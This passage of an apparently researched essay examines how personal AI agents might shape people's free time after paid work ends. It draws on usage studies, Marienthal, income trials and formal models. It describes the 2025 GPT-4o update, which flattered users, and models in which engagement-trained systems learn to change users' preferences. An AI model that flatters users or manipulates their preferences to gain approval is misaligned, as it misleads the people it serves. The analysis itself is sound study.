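By June 2025, more than 70% of ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with paid work, up from about half in June 2024. Around 29% of all messages asked for practical guidance, a category that includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas for creative projects. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of all messages. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, but people were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so that share came to nearly 50 million messages a day.

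The sample shows that people use AI heavily for their own pursuits while they still have jobs, but not who thought of those pursuits. If Ruth asked ChatGPT how to breathe while singing, her message would count as practical guidance whether she had sung for years or ChatGPT had suggested singing the day before.

The researchers also compared messages that asked ChatGPT for information or advice with messages that told it to produce something, such as a draft or code. Requests for information or advice were growing faster and got better ratings, both from users and from a model that judged how satisfied users seemed. This is encouraging for companies that sell personal agents, but the ratings don't measure whether the advice turned out well.

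*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) looked more closely at emotional conversations. Anthropic used automated tools to search about 4.5 million conversations and found 131,484 (2.9%) in which people sought things like coaching, counseling, companionship or relationship advice. People often asked for coaching at moments of change, such as when they were working out what to do next in their careers. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of these conversations, usually for safety reasons, and users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end.

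The low rate of resistance may mean that most people ask for reasonable things, or that Claude goes along with plans a good friend would question. Counting refusals, as the study did, can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic acknowledged that the study also couldn't show whether people's improved mood lasted beyond the conversation.

### Conversations that may weaken people's own judgment

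In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that might leave people less able to run their own lives. An automated system first filtered out conversations unlikely to pose this risk, such as requests for help with code. A Claude model then rated the rest on a scale from no risk to severe risk.

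The researchers looked for three kinds of harm. A conversation may lead someone to believe something false, to adopt a value judgment that isn't really their own, or to act against their own values. All three could happen to Ruth in one evening. Suppose the choir's conductor sends her a curt email and she asks a chatbot what it means. The chatbot tells her he clearly doesn't want her there, though it has seen only the one email. It tells her that her peace of mind matters more than belonging to a group, though she has never thought so. Then it writes a message saying she is leaving, and she sends it unchanged.

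Severe cases were rare. The researchers found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (roughly 1,150 in the sample), of borrowed value judgments in about 1 in 2,100 (roughly 700), and of actions against a person's own values in about 1 in 6,000 (roughly 250). Milder cases were much more common. Rates were also higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the subjects an agent advising people on their free time would deal with most.

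These rates are per conversation, so the risk over a lifetime could be much higher. A person who talks to an agent every day for ten years will have thousands of conversations. If everyone faced the same risk, something that happens once in 1,300 conversations could happen to most people who use an agent this often. The actual share may be smaller, because the risk is probably concentrated in people who are lonely or in crisis.

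Claude rarely took over against someone's will. In many of the worst cases, people repeatedly asked it what to do or had it write their personal messages, then accepted what it gave them with little argument. This makes the problem harder to fix, because an agent that refused these requests would also fail the many people who make the same requests and use the results sensibly.

Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Their most important finding for personal agents is that users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than they approved of conversations in general, so at least at the time, they liked being told what to think or do.

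The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval fell below the usual level when people seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent the messages it wrote for them. Some said they regretted it and should have trusted their intuition. But approval stayed high when people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it.

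A company that judged its agent by ratings could therefore count a mistake as a success. Suppose Ruth gives a thumbs up on the evening she sends the message, and a month later she regrets sending it. The company has a record of her approval but learns of her regret only if she comes back and mentions it. Users who never discover the mistake won't report it at all, so the company will have only their approval.

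There are reasons to be careful with these results. A model decided which conversations were risky. The researchers checked its judgments against people's, but it is hard for anyone to tell from a transcript whether a value judgment is really someone's own. People who click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may not be typical. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and outsiders can't examine the same conversations, but the company had little to gain commercially from finding that people approved of conversations that might harm them. The researchers also found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't establish why, though people may just have become more willing to discuss their private lives with AI.

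### The GPT-4o update

Training a model on users' approval can make it flatter them, as OpenAI had already seen in 2025. On April 25 of that year it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they said, including bad plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, OpenAI explained what it thought had gone wrong. When a company trains a model in this way, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score usually combines several signals, and for this update OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened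 the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had changed several other things at the same time, including how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also said that memory could make the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Personal agents depend on memory, and remembering what a person is proud of makes it easier for an agent to flatter them.

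OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have supported their impression, and it launched the model because of the favorable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI reversed the update within days because the flattery was obvious. Users posted absurd examples online, which showed that the same model was praising everyone. A personal agent's bias could be much harder to notice. If Ruth's agent always agreed that she was too tired for choir, each reply would sound considerate and would differ from what the agent told other users. Only someone who read a whole winter of replies, or compared replies across many users, would see that the agent almost never encouraged people to go.

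### What happens after the conversation

The researchers in these studies saw what people typed and sometimes how they rated the reply, but seldom what they did next. When someone asks Claude whether to leave a job, the log normally ends before the person decides, and even someone who reports back a week later can't know how the decision will turn out in five years.

A personal agent's records could fill part of this gap. Ruth's calendar might show that she went to 30 rehearsals, and her messages might show that she made friends there. But the records would be most complete for activities that involve a phone. If she sang in the kitchen with a neighbor every Thursday, her agent might have no record of it and might infer that she had given up music.

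Even a complete record of what Ruth did wouldn't show what her agent had changed, because she might have found the choir without it. Meta could compare people who set up Muse with those who didn't, but people who try a new agent probably differ from others in ways that also affect how they spend their time. Randomized trials can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets an agent, though a trial of a few months can't show how an agent affects someone over decades of free time.

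OpenAI or Meta could also ask Ruth, a year after she joined the choir or decided not to, whether she was glad of the advice. Her answer would be more informative than a thumbs up the night she got the advice. But if her agent had influenced her during that year in what she cared about, she would be judging its advice by standards it had helped to form.

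## How people without paid work have spent their time

To judge an agent that guides people's free time, we need to know how people spend it without one. In studies of several groups with a lot of free time, or at least more than before, the time alone seldom led people to new pursuits. Those who lost both their jobs and most of their income did less than when they were working. Those who received extra money and worked slightly less spent most of the extra time on leisure.

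None of these groups lived in a post-labor world. Most people around them still had jobs, which affected how much respect someone without a job could expect and who was free to meet on a weekday afternoon. Some of the groups were also very poor, so it takes care to separate the effects of free time from those of poverty and shame.

### An Austrian village after its factory closed

Marienthal, a village about 20 miles from Vienna, grew up around a textile factory that closed in 1929. Two years later, about three-quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment payments. *Marienthal* (first published in German in 1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes how these families lived.

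The research team kept a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories, asked 80 people to write down how they had spent one day, and collected records from the library and the clubs. One researcher, Lotte Danzinger, lived in the village for about six weeks. The team wanted all its members to be useful as well as observe, so they handed out clothing, held free medical consultations and taught courses while taking notes.

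Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them and added another village's books. Most clubs lost members too, despite cutting their fees to almost nothing for the unemployed. The glee club lost 62% of its members, but its singers came mainly from the factory's office staff, who left when the factory closed. Some activities recovered once the first panic had passed. The theater club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, though its manager said he had to push people to act in them.

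*What Will We Do?*, an essay on life after automation, argues that free time does little for adults who didn't learn to love reading or art when they were young. Marienthal's library users already had the habit of reading, yet those who still came in 1931 borrowed half as many books each as readers had in 1929.

The men found it hard to say what they had done all day. One 33-year-old wrote that he woke his sons for school, fetched wood and water, and went out to the field, then added, "In the meantime midday comes around." By the team's count, men spent 35% of their mornings and 41% of their afternoons sitting at home, going for walks or standing around in the street. They spent another 15% or so at the Workmen's Club, where they mostly talked or played cards.

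Many of the women had also lost factory jobs, but they still had to cook, wash and mend, and housework filled three-quarters of their mornings. The team counted from a window how often people stopped as they walked along the main street around noon. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women.

This contrast is the study's best evidence about structure, because husbands and wives shared the same income and lived in the same village. The women had things to do at fixed times, and Jahoda and colleagues saw no sign that they lost track of time as the men did. The comparison isn't perfect, since the men may have felt more ashamed of losing their wages. Still, nearly all the women wanted to go back to the factory, and many said they missed the company as well as the money.

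The men had plenty of company. One December evening there were 86 people in the club, and some of them came back after supper to sit around the stove and tell stories about ghosts and tigers. Their friends were free whenever they were, but hardly anyone needed them to be anywhere or finish anything. An agent that introduced them to more people wouldn't have solved that problem.

New options helped some of the villagers. About 50 women came to a twice-weekly course in pattern design, which was so popular that the team extended it. The course got them out of the house and taught them skills they could use to clothe their children. The village's roughly 130 adolescents were much harder to interest. The team brought in a sports doctor for the boys and organized gymnastics for the girls, but most of them stayed away. Only 15 young people entered an essay competition about their future, although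 the prize was a new pair of trousers. People might have responded similarly to good suggestions from an agent, with some taking them up at once and others ignoring them.

Poverty accounts for part of the villagers' apathy. The team classed 23% of families as still having plans and 70% as resigned, meaning they looked after their homes and children but made no plans. The other 7% had fallen into despair or neglect. Average income fell across these groups, from 34 schillings a month for each adult (counting a child as part of an adult) in families with plans to 19 in the most neglected. A difference of five schillings could decide whether parents had their children's shoes repaired or kept the children at home. Apathy may also have deepened poverty, because people who give up stop looking for ways to earn.

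The relief system gave people another reason to do little. Anyone who took casual work while drawing relief could lose the payments for a long time, and neighbors informed on each other. About 60 people, most of them under 40, had also emigrated, and the researchers thought they had probably been among the most energetic.

The researchers' politics are a further reason for caution. Migrant Knowledge (2020) describes many of Lazarsfeld's researchers as socialists, and Clavey (2019) places the study within the Marxist debates of interwar Austria. But many Marxists at the time expected mass unemployment to cause a revolt, so the team's political allies were not hoping for a finding of apathy.

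### What a job provides besides pay

Jahoda continued to study what the villagers had lost. In 1982, she wrote that a job gives people five things besides money: a structure for their time, contact with people outside the family, a part in some shared purpose, a recognized place in society, and regular activity.

*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) tested this account where it began. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by similarity, then randomly chose which member of each pair would start work in December 2020 and which would wait until April 2021.

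A survey in February 2021 measured Jahoda's five benefits, along with financial strain. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Benefit | Average score while waiting | Gain from starting work |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Recognized place in society | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Regular activity | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.09 |
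| Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Structure for time | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Only 43 people answered these questions, and the last three gains are small enough to be due to chance. The jobs also raised incomes by an average of €392 a month, so money could explain some of the other gains. A year later, the combined score was still higher than that of unemployed people in similar towns, although only about a third of them responded.

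If the pattern is real, it may limit how much personal agents can help. Of these things, a timetable is the easiest for an agent to supply, but it is also where the jobs made the least measurable difference. Respect is much harder because it has to come from other people. An agent could tell Ruth that she sings well, but it would probably mean more if the choir asked her to take a solo.

Participants in the job guarantee had been out of work for at least nine months, yet everyone offered a job after the preparatory training accepted it. The organizers had designed the jobs around each person's needs and limits, roughly as a good curator would do with unpaid activities. It is unclear whether people would be as willing to take up unpaid activities.

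### More money and slightly less work

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports the results of an American trial that gave people money to use as they chose. Two nonprofits paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults, chosen at random, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The recipients were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and the payments raised their household incomes by about 40%. The trial is usually called the OpenResearch study, after the organization where Rhodes works.

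Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. Participants logged their time in a phone app on one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. Leisure, with others or alone, increased more than any other use of time. Time spent on childcare, exercise and self-improvement didn't rise, and time with friends didn't clearly change.

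Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients became more interested in starting a business, but found no clear increase in the number who did. Wanting a project and having some money for it may not be enough to get a person started. The trial can't show whether an agent's help with the first steps would have led more recipients to start a business, because they may have had good reasons to hesitate.

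People who received the payments had a higher sense of well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but it then fell back to the same level. The payments changed their income far more than their working hours, so this result is mainly evidence about the effects of money rather than free time.

In the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, Vivalt declined to judge people for choosing leisure, saying "That just shows what people's actual preferences are." Their choices show what they preferred given the options they knew about and the phones they carried, but not what they would have wanted on reflection. The men of Marienthal had only a card table and a stove, whereas people in the trial had feeds on their phones, so the trial is a baseline for how people spend their time when feeds are available.

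The averages also hide what happened to the people whose lives changed most. The reduction in work seems to have come mainly from people who had no job, rather than from people who worked shorter hours. Suppose 4 of every 100 recipients stopped working and each spent five hours a week on a new sport. The average time spent on sport across all 100 would rise by only 12 minutes a week. So the trial provides little evidence about how people without a job spend their week.

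### Lottery winners, retirees and furloughed workers

Lottery winners can receive enough money to stop working for good. According to Vivalt and colleagues, work fell arguably more in their trial than among the winners that Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote studied in 2001 and Cesarini and colleagues studied in 2017. It fell less than among the winners in a 2023 study by Golosov and colleagues, where about half of the drop came from people who left work entirely. The prizes and the winners differed too much for a close comparison, and the 2001 study was small. Research on winners has also relied largely on official records, which can show that someone stopped earning but not how that person spent the time.

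Retirement shows the effects of losing a work timetable more clearly than unemployment does, because most retirees have a pension and few people think less of them for not working. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, cites a 2021 study by Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans in which lower-income workers gained a sense of meaning and purpose when they retired. Their jobs may have done them more harm than good. Retirees' friends are also likely to retire at around the same time, so they have company during the day. But the study doesn't show that a 30-year-old with four decades to fill would gain the same sense of purpose.

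A Japanese government survey that began in 2024 suggests what might matter for people without paid work. Stevenson reports that respondents' sense of purpose was only weakly related to their income, and that those with little sense of purpose were much less likely to volunteer or take part in their communities. Volunteering may give people a purpose, or people who already have one may be more inclined to volunteer. An agent that sent everyone to volunteer would help only if volunteering gives people a purpose.

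Workers on furlough during the COVID-19 pandemic had little reason to feel ashamed, since millions of others were in the same position. Clara Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026) draws on interviews discussed in a book about work by the anthropologist Claudia Strauss. A woman in Michigan cried with joy when she returned to her job at a visitor center. She said it was less about the money than her sanity, and that she had finished every project in her house. Her remark suggests that people can run out of projects sooner than they expect. But the pandemic had also closed many of the places where she might have found new ones, so her months at home are poor evidence of how people would use free time in ordinary conditions.

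### Close communities and the pressure to conform

Collier worries mainly about how communities would treat their members if people had no jobs. She expects that people would then depend on their relationships for identity and respect. When dignity comes from belonging to a group, she argues, people start to police who can join and how everyone behaves. Work gives people another way to earn respect, through what they do rather than who they know.

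She supports this with three main examples. At the court of Louis XIV, nobles with no need to work spent their days on gossip and disputes over rank. In a Midwestern city in the 1980s, the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied upper-class women who spent much of their time raising money for operas, hospitals and charities, and mixed with a narrow circle of similar people. In Boston's West End in the late 1950s, the sociologist Herbert Gans found working-class Italian Americans who spent nearly all their spare time with the same relatives and childhood friends. They could be warm to each other but might bully a boy for doing too well at school.

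These examples don't isolate the effect of free time. Louis's courtiers were competing for favors from one man, which alone would explain much of the scheming. Most of the West Enders' husbands had jobs, so they were hardly a leisured group, and the people who wanted a different life had already moved away. Ostrander's women come closest to a life without work, and most of them liked it. Collier acknowledges many of these differences. Her examples support the narrower claim that people conform more when one group controls most of the respect they can get.

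Marienthal is a partial test of this claim, since most people there had no job to give them standing elsewhere. Villagers sent the authorities 9 anonymous reports about neighbors' illegal earnings in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, and most of the later ones proved unfounded. That looks like the policing Collier fears, though the relief rules gave people a reason to resent a neighbor who earned on the side. Villagers also fed each other's children, and officials who knew the place well thought the balance between kindness and hostility had stayed about the same.

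Ruth will need other people to sing in a choir, and they will expect things of her. If the choir becomes her whole social life, she could lose most of her friends by leaving it, as some West Enders did when they moved to the suburbs. An agent could help by keeping her in touch with several groups that don't overlap. But if it learned her tastes mainly from her fellow singers, it might keep suggesting things they would approve of.

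### When everyone has free time

If nobody around Ruth had a job either, some of the difficulties in these cases would shrink. She would have less reason to feel ashamed, and more of her friends would be free on weekdays. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that being unemployed together had helped the people of Marienthal. They thought despair might set in at higher incomes in places where only some people lost their jobs, because the unemployed would compare themselves with those still working.

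Obligations could become scarcer, however, because machines would do much of what people now need from each other. Ostrander's women had money, respect and company, but several still doubted that their charity work achieved much. One said that the "illusion of being useful" satisfied her. To address this problem, a curator would look for places where someone's absence would matter to other people. For Ruth, it might pass over the large choir with 40 altos and suggest the one in the library, which has three and can't manage without them.

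## Models of a system that shapes preferences over years

Researchers can use mathematical models to study effects that would take decades to observe. They can work out what follows from a set of assumptions, but not what will actually happen to Ruth. Even under quite mild assumptions, a system meant to help her can serve her badly.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a well-meaning party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The platform's only goal in their model is to benefit its users, but it can't observe benefit, so it uses how long they stay as a measure.

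Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, and its judgment defines what benefits the user. After each video, the impulsive side keeps her watching with probability p, before she has made any decision. If it doesn't, the reflective side can leave. The reflective side still wants another video with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gains nothing from watching more. A video it wants is worth v on average, and with every video she gives up W, the value of what she could have done with the time.

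A session therefore has two parts. If the chance of having had enough is 1 in 5 after each video, the part Ruth wants lasts five videos on average, or 1/(1 − q) in general, and each of those videos leaves her better off by v − W. Then comes an overrun that lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

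The overrun adds to the first total and subtracts from the second. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching, with v fixed at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8. The numbers are invented.

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Average videos watched | Average benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above about 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

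In the last row, Ruth's reflective side expects a loss, so she doesn't open the app. In the platform's data, her viewing would rise steadily and then stop overnight. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If better videos held Ruth's reflective interest for longer, with no pull from impulse, she might again watch nine, but her benefit would be 18 instead of 6. A platform that recorded only session length couldn't distinguish these cases.

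Impulse is also not always harmful. A funny choir clip may be both hard to stop watching and worth watching. If the value of each video rose from 3 toward 4 as p rose from 0 toward 1, Ruth's benefit would peak at about 11.5, when p is around 0.55, and then fall. Use can also diverge from benefit without any impulse, for example if a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An agent that took ten messages to settle something simple would have the same fault.

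To help tell good use from bad, a platform could survey people after their sessions and compare the answers by session length. Among long sessions, the model predicts that benefit rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If Ruth meant to watch five videos and watched nine, her overrun of four implies that p is 0.8. Minimizing regret alone would be a poor goal, though, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

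Behavior also contains clues. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the extra viewing is probably not doing them much good. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. And if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

A personal agent could collect much of this evidence more easily than a feed could. But the model assumes that the user can roughly predict what a session will be worth to her, and that her tastes stay the same.

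Ruth could also try to retrain the feed by skipping clips she would rather not watch. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. Suppose she opens every choir clip and watches it for 10 seconds, but watches a renovation clip for 30 seconds whenever she opens one. An algorithm that maximizes viewing time will show her choir clips over renovation clips only if she opens fewer than a third of the renovation clips. Each time she skips one, she gives up a small pleasure now for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm if they plan ahead beyond a certain threshold, and that otherwise it steers them.

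The threshold can be high, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings no other reward, can lower it considerably. It seems even easier for a person to tell her agent "I want to sing", but this will help only if the agent gives her words some weight when her behavior contradicts them.

### A pastime, a project and a game

Over years, an agent can also change what Ruth wants. Suppose it makes one suggestion a month, and its makers judge it by how many she accepts. It could suggest an easy pastime, such as a new series to watch, which she accepts with probability 0.8 every time. Or it could suggest a hard project, the choir, which she accepts with probability 0.2 at first. Each suggestion makes her a little more interested, so this probability rises by 0.05 a time until it reaches 0.9 with the fifteenth suggestion. (These numbers are invented too.)

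Over 24 months, the pastime brings 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 expected acceptances. The project brings 16.35, with 8.25 from its first 15 suggestions and 0.9 from each of the other nine. Over 120 months, the pastime brings 96 and the project 102.75. The project overtakes the pastime only after about 52 months, because it falls 3.9 acceptances behind in the first year and later gains at most 0.1 a month.

A company that planned two years ahead would therefore have its agent suggest the pastime, while one that planned ten years ahead would have it suggest the project. Mixing the two wouldn't help, because the project brings benefits only after a long run of suggestions.

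Losing customers has much the same effect as impatience. If 3 in every 100 remaining users left each month, the pastime would produce more expected acceptances per user (26.7 against 25.4) however far ahead the company planned. A company would have a commercial reason to help Ruth become a singer only if it was patient and its customers were loyal.

The calculation would be the same if the agent suggested a compulsive game instead of the choir. Ruth finds the game dull at first, but each prompt draws her in a little further, with the same probabilities as before. An agent that planned ten years ahead would therefore suggest the game as readily as the choir. A longer planning horizon keeps the agent from favoring immediate results, but it doesn't help the agent distinguish good changes in Ruth's preferences from bad ones.

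Asking Ruth how long she had meant to play might reveal a problem with the game at first, while she was still playing longer than she intended. But if the game also made her intend to play longer, the gap would shrink and the question would no longer reveal the problem. Ruth would like to become someone who loves singing but not someone who can't stop playing, and the count of acceptances doesn't measure this difference between the choir and the game.

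### Which Ruth should the agent serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with two invented users. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but once he has seen some he wants more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but after exercising she is glad of the nudges.

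Bob and Diana both start by scoring the AI's intervention at −100 and inaction at 10. Once the AI has changed them, they score the intervention at 100. Over two rounds, intervening totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three rounds, intervening totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only these numbers can do both.

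Designers normally give an AI system a reward function, a fixed rule for scoring what happens. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the scores depend on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, moods and beliefs, and the AI's actions can change that state. Someone then has to decide which state of mind's scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find a problem with each. The table applies all eight to Ruth.

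| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ruth's at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please later |
| Ruth's at the end | The agent can do anything to her that she ends up approving of |
| Ruth's at the start | The agent holds her to wishes she has dropped |
| That of the Ruth who would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
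| Ruth's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how her preferences develop | The agent may have to do almost nothing |
| Ruth's now, counting only the next step | The agent plans poorly and can still use clickbait |
| That of one version of Ruth the designers pick | The designers may pick the wrong version |
| Every possible Ruth's, and none may end up worse off than without the agent | One version's objection can block a good suggestion |

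Systems that learn to maximize total engagement over time come closest to the first row. Each click counts when the user makes it, whatever she thought earlier. Changing the user is one way to get more clicks later, so a training process that searches for the highest total can find this strategy even if no engineer intended it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the user has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If she gives higher scores on average in the second state, influencing her becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. The same happens in the monthly example, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8.

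Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is closer to the second row, since people rate an answer after reading it. This can reward the chatbot for persuading or flattering them, as seems to have happened in the GPT-4o update.

An agent that serves the Ruth who first set it up seems to have nothing to gain from changing her, but it might send her to the choir every Tuesday for years after she had come to dread it. One of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant loyal to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

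Neither a short planning horizon nor a long one is safe in general. A system with a short horizon has fewer reasons to influence people than one with a long horizon, because it gains nothing from slow changes. But it still gains from clickbait, which works at once and damages users' trust later. A system with a longer horizon can take that damage into account, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

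The approach in the last row is the most cautious. It might allow the choir if Ruth wants to sing now and is glad of it later. But on a wet Tuesday she may want to stay at home, and if her mood that evening counts as a separate version of her, that version can veto the suggestion. The designers have to decide whether it counts, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't directly express preferences about one's own preferences. This is a serious gap for someone like Ruth, who wants to care more about singing than she does now. Their examples are also tiny, and they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

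### Limits on how much an agent may change someone

Designers could instead limit how far an agent changes a person, without deciding which changes are good. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a formula for this. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have with the agent to those she would have under some baseline, such as an agent that intervenes as little as possible. If gap(t) is the distance between them at time t, the agent must satisfy two conditions:

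gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t

gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

Here δ is the largest distance allowed at any one time, and B is the largest total distance allowed over the whole period.

Suppose Ruth's preference is measured by her chance of accepting the choir, which would have stayed at 0.2 without the agent. If δ is 0.3, the agent has to stop after six suggestions, when the chance reaches 0.5. This limit keeps the compulsive game from taking over her life, but it also stops the agent from raising her interest in the choir any further. An agent that maximized acceptances would then never suggest the choir, however far ahead it planned, because her chance of accepting it could not rise above 0.5, while her chance of accepting the pastime is 0.8.

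If B is also 0.3, the first three suggestions use up the budget (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15), when Ruth's chance of accepting is only 0.35. The sum keeps growing every month even if the suggestions stop, because the gap remains. A single lasting change of 0.05 would use up the budget in six months. A budget meant to last for decades would need a much larger B, which could permit a large change early on. As written, Kanwal and Tran's formula uses δ to limit the distance from the baseline, so a slow change counts as much as a fast one, although they describe δ as a limit on the speed of change.

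Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or how large B and δ should be. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. Ruth's baseline could be a friend who sings. If the friend's encouragement would have raised her chance of accepting the choir to 0.6, a δ of 0.3 would let the agent raise it to 0.9. The friend wouldn't have encouraged the game, so the limit on the game would stay at 0.5. This works better, but only because someone has already decided what a good friend would encourage. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

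Their proposal includes other conditions that might separate the choir from the game. One limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The game would violate this condition if Ruth kept playing while wishing she didn't. Another requires her to approve, at the end, of how things went, but by then the game may have changed what she approves of.

### An agent that holds people to their past

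Memory gives an agent a different sort of influence, because it can hold people back as well as lead them somewhere new. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, over as many as 10,000 steps. They represented each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. A second point, which drifted over time, represented the values that would best suit the person's circumstances.

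At each step, the assistant moves its picture of the person a fraction λ of the way toward the values the person holds now. Four things move the person:

- a pull of strength α toward the assistant's picture
- a pull of strength w toward the values that suit current circumstances
- a pull toward the average of the person's friends
- a little random exploration

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant's picture of a person influences that person. The picture averages over the person's past, so this influence pulls them back toward who they used to be.

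For one person without friends or random exploration, and with circumstances that change at a steady rate, they derive how far the person falls behind. Measured in steps of change, the lag is

(α + λ)/(λ × w)

With the default w of 0.05, a person whom the assistant doesn't influence lags by 20 steps. With the default values of 0.1 for α and λ, the lag doubles to 40 steps. Raising α to 0.5 increases it to 120, because the assistant then pulls the person strongly toward an out-of-date picture. If λ also rises to 0.5, so that the assistant learns faster, the lag falls back to 40.

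People in the simulation use their assistants less when the assistant's picture of their values differs from their actual values. But this difference depends on how fast the assistant learns and how fast circumstances change, not on how strongly the assistant pulls. With the default λ, the difference is always 10 steps. Someone 120 steps behind her circumstances would therefore find her assistant only slightly out of date and go on trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and show that flattery makes it harder to escape by hiding even this small difference.

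They also tested sudden changes. The stronger the pull, the longer people took to regain 90% of their earlier well-being. After an extreme shock, a group with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while a group with α = 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

The end of paid work could be a shock of this kind. An agent that had spent ten years learning to keep Ruth's evenings free before early shifts might still do so after the shifts ended, and turn down rehearsals she could now attend.

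Some evidence suggests that real assistants lag in this way. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether they keep relying on an old preference after an event in the user's life implies a new one that the user hasn't stated. It links their errors to an earlier finding that language models favor older evidence over newer context.

However, the simulation's main result depends heavily on its assumptions. The simulated assistant can influence people only by pulling them toward their past, so more influence is almost certain to leave them further behind. It can't notice that someone has been humming all week and suggest a choir. The simulation's steps also don't correspond to days or months, so the lags can't be converted into years. Finding out how strong the pull is would require trials with real people.

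The simulation also treats the values that best fit the surrounding society as the best ones to have. If everyone around Ruth were content to watch videos, her wish to sing would count as poor adaptation. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical claim, and that resisting society may sometimes be morally necessary.

Their remedy is an assistant that influences a person less and learns faster when her values no longer suit her circumstances. It works in the simulation, but the formula uses the distance between her values and the ones that would suit her best. The simulation supplies that distance, while a real agent would have to guess it. If the agent already knew what would suit Ruth best, most of the problem would be solved.

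Tomašev and colleagues, who draw on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew, also object that an assistant which learns only from the past gives no weight to a person's future selves.

### When one system supplies all the options

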